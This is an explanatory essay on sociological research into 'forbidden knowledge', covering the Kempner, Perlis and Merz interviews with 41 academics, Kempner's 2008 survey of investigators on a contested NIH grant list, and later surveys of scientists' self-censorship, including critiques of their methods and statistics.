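# How scientists decide what not to study: the "forbidden knowledge" research of Kempner, Perlis and Merz

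## What did the researchers set out to learn, and how did they study it?

Forbidden knowledge is knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce. Philosophers and bioethicists have mostly treated it as a matter of principle, asking what nobody should know. To learn how it works in practice, the sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 41 academics at universities in the United States in 2002 and 2003, in fields from microbiology to sociology. She asked them what they and their colleagues had decided not to study, and why.

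Kempner published the first results with Clifford Perlis and Jon Merz in a short paper in *Science* in 2005. Six years later, Kempner, Merz and Charles Bosk published the full account, *Forbidden Knowledge* (2011), which used the interviews to explain how scientists come to leave questions alone. (Merz worked at the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Bioethics and Bosk in the university's sociology department.) The two papers share a main title and draw on the same 41 interviews, so the 2011 paper is not an independent replication of the 2005 one.

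The team wanted to know which topics and methods researchers treat as off limits, what keeps them away, and how they learn where the limits are. Sociologists had long studied how scientists make knowledge, but the absence of knowledge is harder to study because an experiment that nobody ran leaves nothing to observe. Kempner and colleagues reasoned that since scientists choose their questions, they can describe at least some of the ones they turned down.

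### What counts as forbidden knowledge

According to the 2011 paper, earlier writers recognised two kinds of forbidden knowledge. One is knowledge that researchers could obtain only by unacceptable means, such as the Nazi experiments on human beings. The other is knowledge that people think dangerous or sacrilegious in itself, because they believe it would give humans powers that belong to God or upset a sacred order.

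The team's publications classify forbidden knowledge differently. The Science paper has three headings: unacceptable means, danger (weapons of mass destruction, or research on sexual practices that undermine social norms), and prohibition by a religious, moral or secular authority, with human cloning as the example. Kempner's later handbook chapter, *The production of forbidden knowledge* (2015), returns to two, methodological and consequentialist, and puts both threats to the social order and violations of a sacred natural order under the second. The number of headings matters little. Human cloning could plausibly go under any of them, so they work better as a list of reasons for forbidding something than as categories for sorting topics.

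Some earlier writers also considered timing. In *The Presumptions of Science*, the biologist Sinsheimer (1978) preferred the word "inopportune" to "forbidden". He compared science to a developing organism, whose genetic information must emerge in an orderly pattern to avoid disaster, and asked whether a society might likewise learn some things too early.

Kempner and colleagues objected that most of this writing treated the contents of forbidden knowledge as fixed, universal and obvious. They thought none of that was true. The arguments over cloning and stem cells went differently in the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Nobody can be sure what knowledge will lead to before having it. People who agree on a principle still disagree about whether a particular study violates it. So the researchers asked how knowledge comes to be forbidden, rather than what knowledge is forbidden.

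Under this definition, forbidden knowledge is whatever people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to study, so a biologist who avoids a catastrophic experiment counts the same as a sociologist who avoids an embarrassing question. The study can therefore describe what researchers avoid, but it can't determine whether avoiding it was wise.

Forbidden knowledge is one kind of nonknowledge, meaning what nobody knows because people or institutions did not pursue it. Scholars have not settled on terms for this subject. The historian Robert Proctor proposed "agnotology" for the study of ignorance as something that people produce. David Hess, a scholar of science and technology, prefers "undone science", for research that social movements or civil society groups want but that goes unfunded or ignored. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010), a paper that Kempner co-wrote, describes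 a narrower use of "nonknowledge" by the sociologist Matthias Gross. He keeps the word for gaps that researchers think worth filling and calls the gaps they think dangerous or pointless "negative knowledge". Forbidden knowledge would not be nonknowledge in Gross's sense, but the 2011 paper uses the word in its wide sense. Gross's distinction is still a useful reminder that the same unstudied question can look like a scandalous gap to a campaign group and a sensible omission to the scientists who chose not to study it.

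### Written limits, unwritten limits and self-censorship

The team sorted the pressures on researchers into two groups. A formal constraint is a written, enforceable limit on research, such as a law, a funding ban or an ethics board's ruling. American examples in the 2011 paper include restrictions on human cloning and on the use of fetal tissue, and the federal requirement that an institutional review board (IRB), a committee at the research institution, approve research on human subjects. An informal constraint is an unwritten limit, such as fear of public attack, colleagues' disapproval, or the displeasure of a company that lets a researcher in to collect data.

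Formal and informal constraints are not always easy to separate. Federal rules require IRB review, but each board is local, its members rotate, and boards interpret the same rules differently. A researcher who guesses that the board would refuse a study may never submit it. In that case the rule is formal, but the researcher's own guess stopped the study.

*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a later paper, makes a similar distinction between "hard" censorship, where people use power to stop an idea from spreading, and "soft" censorship, which works through social punishment or the threat of it. Both terms concern the spread of ideas, whereas Kempner's informal constraints start earlier, when a researcher is still choosing a question.

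Self-censorship is a researcher's decision to drop, reshape, disguise or not publish work because of the reaction they expect. The textbook case is Descartes, who held back *The World* and the *Treatise on Man* after learning how the authorities had punished Galileo. Both appeared only after his death. Self-restraint can look the same from outside, but the researcher holds work back because they judge that it would do harm. The usual example is the moratorium on recombinant DNA work that biologists associate with the 1975 Asilomar conference. Even there the motives were probably mixed, because, as Kempner and colleagues point out, a moratorium also reassures the public and helps to keep outside regulators away.

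### The puzzle

The 2011 paper examines how scientists live with an apparent contradiction. They say that the search for knowledge is unconditionally good, and the respondents described science much as the sociologist Max Weber did, as a calling. Yet scientists regularly rule out questions, and do so so openly that they must be aware of it.

A person can value knowledge for its own sake and still think that other goods sometimes outweigh it, just as a believer in free speech can support libel laws. Dropping a line of research contradicts only the stronger view that no consequence could justify leaving a question alone. Of the 41 respondents, 28 came close to that view by agreeing that scientists have a responsibility to seek and report the truth regardless of its ethical, legal, moral and social implications. But Kempner and colleagues do not match those 28 to the people who described dropping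 work, so it is unclear how many did both. They explain the apparent contradiction through the stories that scientists tell about colleagues who got into trouble.

### Choosing the 41

The team began with 10 pilot interviews with researchers in fields including psychiatry, psychology, epidemiology, genetics, economics, criminology and physics, and used what they heard to design the main study. The main study's 41 interviews were in addition to these 10.

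For most fields, the researchers took the ten top-ranked universities in the 2002 *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, obtained lists of faculty and drew names at random. Drug and alcohol research is spread over several disciplines, so no ranking would have worked. For that field, they searched a database of grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, for scientists funded in 2001–2002 to study addiction and related problems. When someone refused or did not answer, the researchers drew another name.

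They picked the fields because each had some likely source of trouble:

| Field | Interviewed | Why the team included it |
|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 10 | Sociologists portray the social order at close range |
| Microbiology | 9 | Public argument about limits on science often concerns it |
| Drug and alcohol research | 9 | Its subject is stigmatised behaviour, typically in marginalised groups |
| Neuroscience | 6 | Public argument about limits on science often concerns it |
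| Industrial and organisational psychology | 6 | Its researchers have links with companies |
| Computer science | 1 | Some of the work, such as encryption, interests national security agencies |

In all, the researchers approached 95 people, reached 76 and interviewed 41 (43% of those approached and 54% of those reached). They interviewed only one computer scientist, too few to represent that field. Response rates did not differ detectably among the other fields (χ² = 4.4 with 5 degrees of freedom, P = 0.49), but with so few people in each field, only a large difference would have been detectable.

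The respondents were 31 men and 10 women, with a median age of 46. Twenty-one were full professors, but 12 were assistant professors, who are earlier in their careers. The team said the sample was too small to compare respondents by gender, age, rank or discipline.

### The interview and the coding

Kempner conducted the interviews, 38 by telephone and three in person, and each lasted 30 to 45 minutes. One microbiologist refused to talk until Kempner had proved her university affiliation, in case she was working for an animal rights group.

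She told respondents that the study was about forbidden knowledge and then questioned them in four parts. First, they named a prominent example from their own field and said whether the problem had been the question, the methods or the findings. Second, they said whether their own work had ever been the target of controversy, and whether they or a colleague had avoided a topic because it seemed off limits. Third, they answered closed questions about practices and experiences. Finally, they agreed or disagreed with four statements about the duty to seek truth whatever its implications, society's right to limit research, and whether a journal editor should reject a paper for unethical methods or for results that clash with social norms.

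Two features of this script probably shaped the answers. The papers define forbidden knowledge as too sensitive, *dangerous* or taboo to produce, but the respondents heard "too taboo, sensitive or controversial". A person with that wording in mind will think of disputes before hazards. And because the interview opened with a request for a famous case, every respondent had a story about somebody's trouble fresh in mind when they came to discuss their own choices. The 2011 paper gives such stories a central part in how scientists learn what to avoid, which may well be right, but respondents told some of them because Kempner asked.

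The team transcribed the recordings, developed coding categories from the transcripts, and revised them over several rounds. The codes followed a reporter's questions: who the story was about, what the research concerned, at what stage the trouble arose, how the constraint took effect, why, and where it started (among scientists, with public officials, or with campaigners). Three coders divided the transcripts, two of them checked each one, and they settled disagreements by consensus. This is ordinary practice for qualitative work. The paper does not report how often the coders initially disagreed, so readers cannot judge how clear-cut the categories were.

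### What 41 interviews can support

In their Science paper, the researchers say they chose diverse fields to gauge the "range, rather than prevalence" of experiences. The design suits that purpose. If even one respondent changed a survey question to head off a complaint, that is enough to show that such changes happen, and the interview can show how the researcher reasoned about it. Frickel and colleagues similarly argue that interviews are a good way to explore a subject nobody has studied systematically, and they leave open how far the results generalise.

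*Forbidden Knowledge, with Irony*, a blog post published the same day as the 2005 *Science* article, called the sample small and probably not very generalisable, and complained that the article had almost nothing on commercial pressure. A reply under the post, apparently from the research team, said that the interviews had also turned up commercial constraints, but that those examples had been cut from the article and would appear in later ones. The 2011 paper includes some, from psychologists who needed companies' permission to collect data.

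The choice of respondents limits the study more seriously than their number does. The team deliberately looked for successful academics, reasoning that such people know how to navigate the politics of research. But scientists whose careers ended in controversy are unlikely to be on the faculty list of a top-ten department, as are students who gave up on a subject and left. The respondents also reported on themselves, from memory, to a stranger. Some questions covered "you or a colleague" together, so a yes does not show whether the respondent ever avoided anything. Respondents also could not report questions that had never occurred to them. Kempner and colleagues call these "unknown unknowns" and concede that interviews cannot detect them. The study therefore misses the most thorough kind of avoidance, in which a field trains its members so well that the question never comes up.

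The percentages in the two papers need particular care. Take the most striking one in the Science paper, that 42% of researchers described how others had targeted their own work for censure. Of 41 people, that is 17. Suppose, generously, that the 41 were a simple random sample of some large population of academics. The Wilson formula, a standard method for small samples, gives the 95% interval for the true share as

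(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 17/41 = 0.415, n = 41 and z = 1.96, the 95% interval is (0.461 ± 0.158) / 1.094, or roughly 28% to 57%. So even on the most favorable assumption, the figure is compatible with anything from a little over a quarter of academics to a clear majority.

That assumption is too optimistic, because the interval accounts only for random sampling error and not for the 54 people whom the team approached but did not interview. The share among all 95 could be anywhere from 18% (17 people), if none of those 54 had ever been a target, to 75% (71 people), if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the data don't rule out a figure well outside the 28–57% range. The team also drew the 95 from fields it had picked for their likely sensitivity, in proportions that don't match any real population of scientists. To find out how common a reaction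 is, a researcher needs a defined group and a way to count the reaction within it. Kempner attempted something closer to this in 2008, with a survey of scientists whose federal grants had come under political attack.

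## What limits did scientists report, and how did they learn them?

The respondents talked mostly about unwritten limits. In HealthDay's *Scientists Shy Away From Controversial Research* (2005), Kempner called this the biggest surprise of the study. CBS News reported that half of the 41 respondents felt constrained by formal limits and even more by informal ones, but it gave no number for the second group. In a sample this small, "even more" could mean two or three additional people, so the respondents' descriptions are better evidence of informal constraints.

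The 42% whose own work had been a target for censure (a figure that HealthDay also gave) had not necessarily dropped any research because of it. Kempner and colleagues report in the 2011 paper that 39% of respondents, or 16 people, said that they or their colleagues had chosen not to pursue or publish research because it contradicted their discipline's accepted dogma.

Because the figure includes colleagues, it is not the share of scientists who censor themselves, and the two could be far apart. Suppose that each scientist has the same chance p of having avoided such work, and that each respondent knows the histories of n people, including their own. The chance that a respondent says yes is then

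1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If respondents know only about themselves (n = 1), 39% saying yes means that 39% of scientists have censored themselves (p). If they also know about ten colleagues (n = 11), p is 4.4%. This calculation is simplified, because colleagues influence one another and often don't say why they dropped a project. Still, the 39% is compatible with self-censorship being common or fairly rare.

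### What respondents thought about limits in principle

The 2011 paper gives these counts for the four statements that closed each interview:

| Statement | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neither | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists must seek and report the truth regardless of its ethical, legal, moral and social implications | 1 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 17 |
| Society has the right to limit what scientists study and how | 5 | 10 | 2 | 14 | 9 |
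| A journal editor should reject a paper if the data were collected unethically | 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 27 |
| A journal editor should reject a paper if its results would undermine or clash with social norms | 29 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

(The second row adds up to 40. The paper prints 7% beside the 2, which would be right for three people, so the 2 is probably a misprint.)

Of the 41 respondents, 28 agreed with the first statement and 23 with the second, so at least 10 (28 + 23 − 41) agreed with both. Thirty-six agreed with the third statement, that editors should reject unethically gathered data. At least 23 of them, more than half the sample, also agreed with the first, that scientists must report the truth whatever its ethical implications.

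Taken literally, those two views conflict. Most respondents seem to have reconciled them by separating how scientists gather data from what the data show. When Kempner pressed them, most accepted formal rules that protect research subjects. They objected to limits on properly obtained findings, and 37 of the 41 opposed rejecting a paper because its results clash with social norms. They also scorned limits they attributed to electoral politics, and their main example was the restrictions on stem cell research. Many wanted scientists, not legislators, to decide what is too dangerous to study.

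The geneticist Michael Wendl made the same distinction in a letter about the original paper, which *Science* (2005) printed that June with two others and a reply. Wendl argued that only the means are forbidden in the case of the Nazi experiments, since researchers can study how to treat hypothermia with computer simulations, animal models or trials with informed consent. Kempner, Perlis and Merz answered that their definition was deliberately broad, and that knowledge would stop being forbidden once somebody found an ethical way to get it. Their answer largely concedes Wendl's point for cases where the objection is to the method. It doesn't address cases where researchers could gather the data ethically but still avoid doing so, which make up most of what the respondents described.

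Almost none of the respondents wanted editors to reject papers for offending social norms, but several would never have written such a paper themselves.

### How a story becomes a limit

Kempner and colleagues use the term "cautionary tales" for the stories that teach scientists these limits. In such a story, a researcher comes under attack after publishing something or merely starting a study. As the story spreads through the department or the field, other researchers infer that a limit exists and roughly where it lies. They then expect trouble if they cross it, and this expectation deters them as effectively as a written rule would. Respondents mentioned this kind of anticipation more often than any other constraint.

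Three of the tales respondents told most often are famous. Stanley Milgram had volunteers give what they believed were painful electric shocks to a stranger. Laud Humphreys studied men who had anonymous sex in public toilets. Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray wrote *The Bell Curve*, on intelligence and class in American life, which became notorious for its treatment of race. Methods courses and the ethics training for federally funded researchers now teach such cases as examples of what not to do. Respondents also told tales known only within one department or narrow field, and said these were just as influential.

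Critics of Milgram and Humphreys objected mainly to how the two researchers treated the people they studied, while critics of *The Bell Curve* objected largely to its conclusions. A student who hears all three famous examples as stories of colleagues in trouble could easily miss this difference and conclude only that some subjects are bad for a career.

Respondents enjoyed disputes among specialists, which produce new studies, papers and grants. They dreaded disputes with politicians or the public, which take up time, threaten funding and can spread from one researcher to everybody working on the same question. Many discovered a limit only after crossing it, when a legislator, a newspaper, an activist or an ethics board complained.

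Interviews cannot easily establish that the stories came before the decision to avoid a topic. Somebody who never wanted to study genes and intelligence can cite *The Bell Curve* afterwards as a respectable reason. Kempner and colleagues allow for this, saying that scientists use the stories both to locate boundaries and to justify staying inside them. Only the first use makes a story a cause of the avoidance, and the individual cases provide uneven evidence for that use.

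### Politicians and the public

The best example of the full sequence came from a drug and alcohol researcher who thought some studies "unwise" in the United States, though ethical and common in other countries. One such study would examine controlled drinking, in which people with alcohol problems learn to drink moderately instead of quitting. This approach contradicts Alcoholics Anonymous's position that alcoholics must not drink at all.

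When Kempner asked the respondent how he knew that controlled drinking was off limits, he said that American colleagues who had studied it had received bad publicity and lost funding, and that some had left the field. A state government withdrew one colleague's grant when the state's council on drug and alcohol abuse found out about the study, and that colleague gave up addiction research entirely. The respondent also remembered a congressman who held up a budget worth billions of dollars until the NIH agreed not to fund a study of marijuana and sexual behavior. As a result, he said, hardly anybody in the United States studied controlled drinking any more.

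The account includes every step: the attacks, the stories, the inferred boundary and the avoidance. The stories come from his memory and may be exaggerated, but that matters less here than it would in a history of the grants, because a researcher who believes an exaggerated story will still avoid the subject.

Another drug researcher's account fits less well. His group knew of a treatment for cocaine addiction that he said worked very well, in which patients receive vouchers for goods and services each time they provide a clean urine sample. Whenever he suggested studying it, the group discussed the idea and decided against it because they thought the public would not accept paying people to stay off cocaine. Kempner asked whether something had happened to make him think so. He said it was an intuition, and asked her to imagine the story on the front page of the local paper.

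Kempner and colleagues attribute that intuition to earlier controversies. They may well be right, but the respondent anticipated a controversy without mentioning any earlier one. He also reasoned that a treatment no community would adopt is of limited use even if it succeeds in a laboratory. His decision was therefore partly a judgment about whether the research would be worth doing, and not only fear of a scandal.

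### Companies that control access

The industrial psychologists needed companies' permission to collect data. One of them had wanted to ask job applicants how they felt about a company's selection procedure, but the company did not want those questions in the survey. He dropped them so that he would have a study he could publish.

His student fared worse and could not finish her thesis as planned. She wanted to study workplaces where sexual harassment is common, but had great trouble finding organisations willing to ask their staff the questions. He thought they feared the legal consequences of holding data that documented a problem. She rebuilt the thesis around a similar but less controversial subject. Another psychologist, who studied diversity in companies, tried to ask about a backlash among white men but sometimes backed off when the sponsor became nervous.

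Researchers learned of this limit directly, when companies refused to take part, and didn't have to infer it from a colleague's misfortune. The refusals leave a gap in what anyone knows about harassment at work, and the gap is likely to be largest at the companies with the most to hide. If only employers with a good record agree to take part, published studies will make harassment look rarer than it is.

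In another of the June letters in *Science*, Owen Williamson, who taught at a community college in Kansas, complained that the original paper had neglected this kind of pressure. He thought that funders who steer research and companies that bury adverse findings about their products were far more dangerous to free inquiry than old worries about things humanity must not know. Kempner, Perlis and Merz agreed that corporate suppression needed attention. But they said the old worries were still alive, and pointed out that the House of Representatives had voted 241 to 155 for a bill to criminalise experiments with human clones, including work aimed at therapies. The harassment thesis adds to Williamson's complaint, since a company can block a study without funding it or owning the results, simply by controlling access to the people the researcher wants to ask.

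### Activists

A psychologist who studied drugs and alcohol ran an anonymous survey about HIV and sexual behavior. An activist accused him of "murderous behavior" because the survey did not identify HIV-positive people who had unsafe sex, so nobody could police them. The activist wrote to the university's administrators and the local police. The psychologist had to defend himself and received official and public support.

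He changed his methods anyway. He became more inclined to ask whether something had happened in the last five years, for example, and less inclined to ask about the current semester, because recent incidents were more likely to create a legal or ethical duty to report them. The research continues, but the data are less precise about when people took risks, which an HIV researcher would presumably want to know. Readers of the published study could not tell that a letter-writing campaign had influenced the wording of a question.

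Kempner and colleagues concede his reaction looks out of proportion to the threat. They suggest the size of the opposition matters less than its power to stop the work. A researcher can ignore a large protest that affects neither funding nor access to subjects, but one persistent person who writes to the right offices can delay a project for months.

In animal research, the threat was physical. One microbiologist avoided work on primates to "lunatic-proof my life as much as possible". According to HealthDay, several respondents chose yeast or mice over dogs because they feared reprisals from animal rights groups. Respondents had heard of razor blades in envelopes and attacks on researchers' homes. A microbiologist who had received no such threats described working at a facility that an activist had apparently found after lying to the police to get staff members' home addresses. The fear had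 some basis, since the groups' protests had included vandalism and bombings, but the interviews give no way to estimate how likely an attack was for any one laboratory.

One respondent, a neuroscientist, thought that activists had also changed research for the better. The neuroscientist said that discussions with animal rights activists had altered their own practice and, in the 1960s and 1970s, had made researchers everywhere more careful about the animals they used. Most laboratories, for instance, moved away from animals bred as pets and towards animals bred for research. Kempner and colleagues take this as evidence against many respondents' accounts of reasonable scientists facing irrational outsiders. A count of abandoned experiments would also be a poor measure of harm, because the neuroscientist was glad that researchers gave up some of their experiments in those decades.

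*Undone Science*, by Frickel and colleagues, also describes how social movements help fill gaps in knowledge by pressing scientists and governments to take up neglected research, such as work on a hazard that no company wants to pay for. Kempner's interviews show that fear of activists also creates gaps, and the same movement can have both effects.

### Colleagues

Many respondents blamed outsiders for the limits on their work, but some of the firmest limits came from their own disciplines. An industrial psychologist said that proof of extrasensory perception would be among psychology's most important findings ever, but that anybody who looked for it would hear whispers in the hall. Colleagues may simply think the research will fail. Every field has to discourage some projects for that reason, and outsiders can't easily tell scientific judgment from taboo.

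Research on genetics and intelligence is a harder case, because not all respondents dismissed it as bad science. One sociologist called the genetic component of intelligence a legitimate academic issue but would not have studied it for a billion dollars, because it was so loaded with ideology. An industrial psychologist was uneasy about showing that African American pupils did worse at school than pupils of European descent, unless the research could trace the difference to a social cause. A neuroscientist said that people who study sexual orientation worry about supplying arguments to centers that treat homosexuality as a disease.

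These three had different reasons. The sociologist doubted that anyone could do the work properly in such a climate. The psychologist and the neuroscientist talked about what others might do with a result, which comes closer to self-restraint. Anyone judging whether the avoidance was justified has to separate these motives.

The psychologist's remark also points to a problem. If researchers will publish a social explanation of a difference but not a genetic one, readers can infer very little about whether genes matter from the absence of genetic findings in the literature. Even when the social explanation is correct, the published evidence for it is weaker than it could have been.

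Several respondents said they published sensitive results rather than withhold them, and took great care over the presentation. One HIV researcher felt obliged to report risky sex among gay men, and included details of how and where the data were collected so that a hostile legislator could not easily take the findings out of context. Some of this care is ordinary good practice. Respondents described it as a professional skill, and it allowed them to keep studying subjects that others had given up.

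In the third letter to *Science*, the psychologist Jefferson Fish argued that social scientists face a special difficulty because they often belong to the groups they study. He said that loyalty to a country, an ethnic group or an employer makes it harder to describe it "warts and all". Kempner, Perlis and Merz replied that belonging to a group can also help a researcher interpret it, and they rejected the contrast between objective hard sciences and subjective soft ones. The interviews partly support Fish, since several sociologists said that biological explanations of inequality were politically suspect in their discipline. But their loyalty was to the discipline's purpose rather than to a group they studied, and researchers outside the social sciences showed the same reluctance.

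### When researchers misjudge the limit

A microbiologist told Kempner that nobody "in their right mind" would write a grant application to study the genetics of race, because the issue was too charged. Kempner and colleagues cite this as a case of a scientist misjudging which research was off-limits, since there was active interest in the subject by the time they published. Their evidence is a collection of essays that the Social Science Research Council had put online by 2006, three or four years after the interview. The microbiologist may have been wrong when interviewed, or the subject may have become more acceptable afterward.

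The worry had a precedent. In 1991 a group of geneticists proposed the Human Genome Diversity Project, which would collect DNA from 500 populations around the world. Henry Greely, a law professor who had been associated with the project, described it in a book review in the same issue of *Science* as the letters. The planners hoped that its findings would undermine racism, and Greely insisted that "populations" was not a code word for race. But he wrote that the project collected more controversy than DNA and never received substantial funding, although the thousand or so cell lines it did assemble went on to support valuable research. So scientists had tried something close to what the microbiologist thought nobody would attempt, and the mixed result could support either view of the risk.

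Mistakes of this kind are hard to correct. People can read, challenge and repeal a written ban. But when a limit exists only in researchers' expectations, someone has to propose the study to find out whether the expected trouble would follow, and the people best placed to propose it have decided not to. An ethics board cannot correct a guess it never hears about, and colleagues who notice that nobody does such studies may conclude that the board forbids them.

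## Does public controversy make scientists change their research?

The 41 interviews could not show how many scientists give up research because they expect trouble. A 2003 dispute in Congress gave Kempner a better chance to find out, because it put a known group of scientists under attack all at once.

### The amendment and the list

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment to the NIH's budget that would have cancelled five grants. Four of them paid for research on sexual behavior, including a study of undocumented Asian sex workers and another of aging men's sexuality. Toomey called the five "much less worthy of taxpayer funding" than research on devastating diseases. The amendment failed in the House by two votes.

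At a congressional hearing that October, several Republicans asked the NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of ten grants, including Toomey's five. The next day a committee staffer meant to send Zerhouni's office the list of ten but sent a longer list by mistake. It named more than 250 grants held by 157 investigators. Most of the grants were for work on sexual behavior, drug use and other matters related to HIV. The Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore the longer list. Some weeks later the Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, said it had written that list.

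Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant on the list anyway. The reviewers found all the studies scientifically sound, and nobody lost funding. The episode is therefore a useful test for a chilling effect, in which a threat discourages people from work that nobody has prohibited.

### What the scientists changed

In *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) asked the investigators how they had reacted. She interviewed 30 of them between October 2005 and June 2006, including eight of the ten whose grants had come up in Congress. She then wrote a survey based on the interviews, sent it to all 162 investigators, and got 82 replies (51%). The interviewees were among those surveyed, so the two sets of answers are not independent.

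About half of the respondents (51%) had removed "red flag" words, such as "gay", "AIDS", "bathhouses" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and abstracts of later NIH applications. One respondent wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Most investigators assumed that the Coalition had compiled its list by searching the NIH's public grant database for such words, so deleting them was a sensible precaution, and NIH project officers often recommended it. Most respondents considered the changes cosmetic. A few said the officers' advice went beyond wording, and one said that following it could mean "doing a different project".

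About a quarter (24%) had gone further than rewording. Some (7%) reframed their studies. One sexuality researcher, for example, switched from studying single people with minority sexual preferences to studying sexual health in monogamous heterosexual marriages. The other 17%, about 14 people, dropped studies or chose not to renew them because they or their administrators thought the work was politically hopeless. These decisions are the clearest source of nonknowledge in the study, although "dropped" may be too strong for some of them. Kempner's example is an interviewee whose group put off revising a proposal about men who have sex with men but meant to return to it later.

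Four respondents changed jobs or countries. Only one left academic research, although the press reported that all four had left academia. Another moved abroad and continued the same research. The other two left posts where they had to fund their own salaries from grants and took research jobs with guaranteed pay.

Ten percent of investigators felt simply proud to have made the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several called being listed a badge of honor and said it made them more determined to finish the work. They also censored themselves, so a scientist's public defiance doesn't reliably predict what they will put in their next grant application.

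The respondents also worried more about the field than about themselves. While 71% agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, only 34% thought it had made them less likely to get NIH money. Kempner argues that they felt safe because they had adapted their applications. That may be right, but the same gap would appear if they assumed that trouble mostly happens to other people.

### Why the survey cannot establish cause

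Kempner states that the study cannot show that the controversy caused the changes. She counted a change as self-censorship only if the respondent attributed it to the controversy. This rule excludes people who lost interest in a subject, but it relies on respondents to judge the cause. They were looking back two to three years, during which they had won some grants and lost others. Someone who gave up condom research after a rejected application in 2005 could sincerely remember the list as the reason.

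The study also had no comparison group. Other federal policies in those years gave scientists reasons to be cautious too. The US Agency for International Development, for example, barred HIV researchers it funded from working with organisations thought to assist sex workers. A group of similar scientists who were not on the list would have helped to separate the list's effect from that of these policies, though not completely. If cautionary tales work as the earlier interviews suggested, unlisted colleagues would have heard about the list and become more careful as well, and the comparison would have understated the list's effect.

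The people who replied may also differ from those who did not. Three investigators declined to take part because they feared that somebody would subpoena the data, while eight were openly enthusiastic. Kempner thought the bias probably ran in both directions. Because she surveyed everybody involved, we can calculate the limits of its effect. The share of all 162 investigators who deleted words would be 26% if none of the 80 missing people had done so and 75% if all of them had. For dropped studies, the same calculation gives 9% to 58%.

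The claim that controversy changed scientists' research is more believable for wording than for topics. A researcher who deletes "bathhouses" from an abstract in case a lobbying group searches for it knows why, and there are few other reasons to delete the word. People abandon a line of research for many reasons at once, and they may not be good at judging afterwards which mattered most.

### Keeping quiet and changing course

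Much of the later survey research on self-censorship concerns what academics are willing to say. For *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues (2024) interviewed 41 scholars to identify ten taboo conclusions, including that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution. The researchers then invited 4,603 psychology professors to take a survey, and 470 answered at least part of it.

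The professors rated, from 0 to 100, how reluctant they would be to share their beliefs about each conclusion in a professional setting. Average reluctance ranged from 26 to 50 across the ten conclusions. For nine of them, professors who thought the conclusion was true were more reluctant to speak, so a field could look more united against an idea than it is. Tenured professors were about as reluctant as the rest, with averages of 40.0 and 40.6. Kempner had also found no pattern by tenure, in a much smaller sample. Clark and colleagues suggest that tenure doesn't protect against ostracism and social media attacks, which the professors feared more than being fired.

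None of this tests Kempner's finding. The survey was not about the aftermath of a particular controversy, and a professor who has never worked on sex differences can score 100 for reluctance even if that reluctance has not prevented any study.

*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reports no new survey, but it adds that scientists may suppress work to spare a colleague trouble or protect a vulnerable group, as well as to protect themselves. Kempner's respondents in 2008 mostly described protecting their funding. The paper also cites a national survey in which 34% of US faculty said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. These figures measure pressure and expected self-censorship, so neither shows how many people changed a study.

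In an April 2025 poll of 760 political scientists, self-censorship was more common in public communication than in research. Times Higher Education reported that more than half were avoiding public communication such as social media posts, while a fifth were not studying certain topics.

### Surveys under stronger pressure

By then the threat was more serious than in 2003. The NIH was cancelling grants, partly by searching them for particular terms. According to Higher Ed Dive, a project at the University of California, Irvine, lost about $256,000 because its grant contained the phrase "workforce diversity", and got the grant back only after court orders.

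Welch and Johnson describe the survey of American scientists that comes closest to repeating Kempner's questions in *Self-censorship, more stress, tougher recruiting*. Techdirt's reprint of their article, *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, reports that since January 2025 over half of the scientists had reviewed or adjusted key words in proposals, almost half had reframed topics, and more than a third had abandoned some research plans. And 43% had warned students or collaborators to be careful about what they said in public, which is one way such limits can spread.

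By late 2025, 21 states had passed laws restricting how universities teach subjects such as race and gender. In Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers*, 29% of respondents in those states said they had avoided research topics because of state law or policy. Since the laws mainly concern teaching, much of this avoidance looks like a chilling effect rather than obedience to a ban.

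| Survey | Who answered | Source of pressure | Changed wording | Dropped or avoided topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner | 82 investigators whose grants came under attack | Controversy in Congress, no grants lost | 51% | 17% |
| Welch and Johnson | US scientists | Federal policy since January 2025 | Over half | Over a third |
| Ithaka S+R | 4,003 US academics | State laws and policies | – | 20% (29% in states with such laws) |
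| Times Higher Education | 760 political scientists | Mainly politics beyond campus | – | About 20% |

The similar figures for wording are weaker evidence than they seem. Welch and Johnson's question covered anyone who had "reviewed" their key words, which would include people who checked a proposal and changed nothing. Ithaka S+R's survey had a response rate of about 3%, and people who resented the laws were presumably more likely to reply. The surveys support Kempner's claim that scientists report changing their topics as well as their language. But they can't show that controversy alone is enough to cause these changes, because by 2025 scientists were also worried about laws and cancelled grants.

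### Disguised research and missing evidence

Grant texts don't depend on anyone's memory, but in 2008 Kempner saw a problem with searching them by keyword. If scientists delete controversial words, the search can find fewer grants even when the NIH is funding just as much of the research.

Government Executive (2026) reported that the number of National Science Foundation (NSF) grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025. (That is a fall of 83%, not the 77% given in the article.) Mentions of "extreme weather" rose over the same period. NSF staff approved fewer climate grants and some applicants apparently switched terms, but the count doesn't show how much each contributed to the fall. People who wanted the government to fund less of this kind of work have the same difficulty. In the Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest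 Point Since 2001*, an analyst who had counted language about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) conceded that applicants might be removing the language and pursuing the same research.

A study described in BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* compared the 2024 and 2025 abstracts of 1,967 NIH grants. Words associated with diversity disappeared at ten times the rate of control words. Comparing two versions of the same grant rules out one explanation for the difference, that the funder chose different projects.

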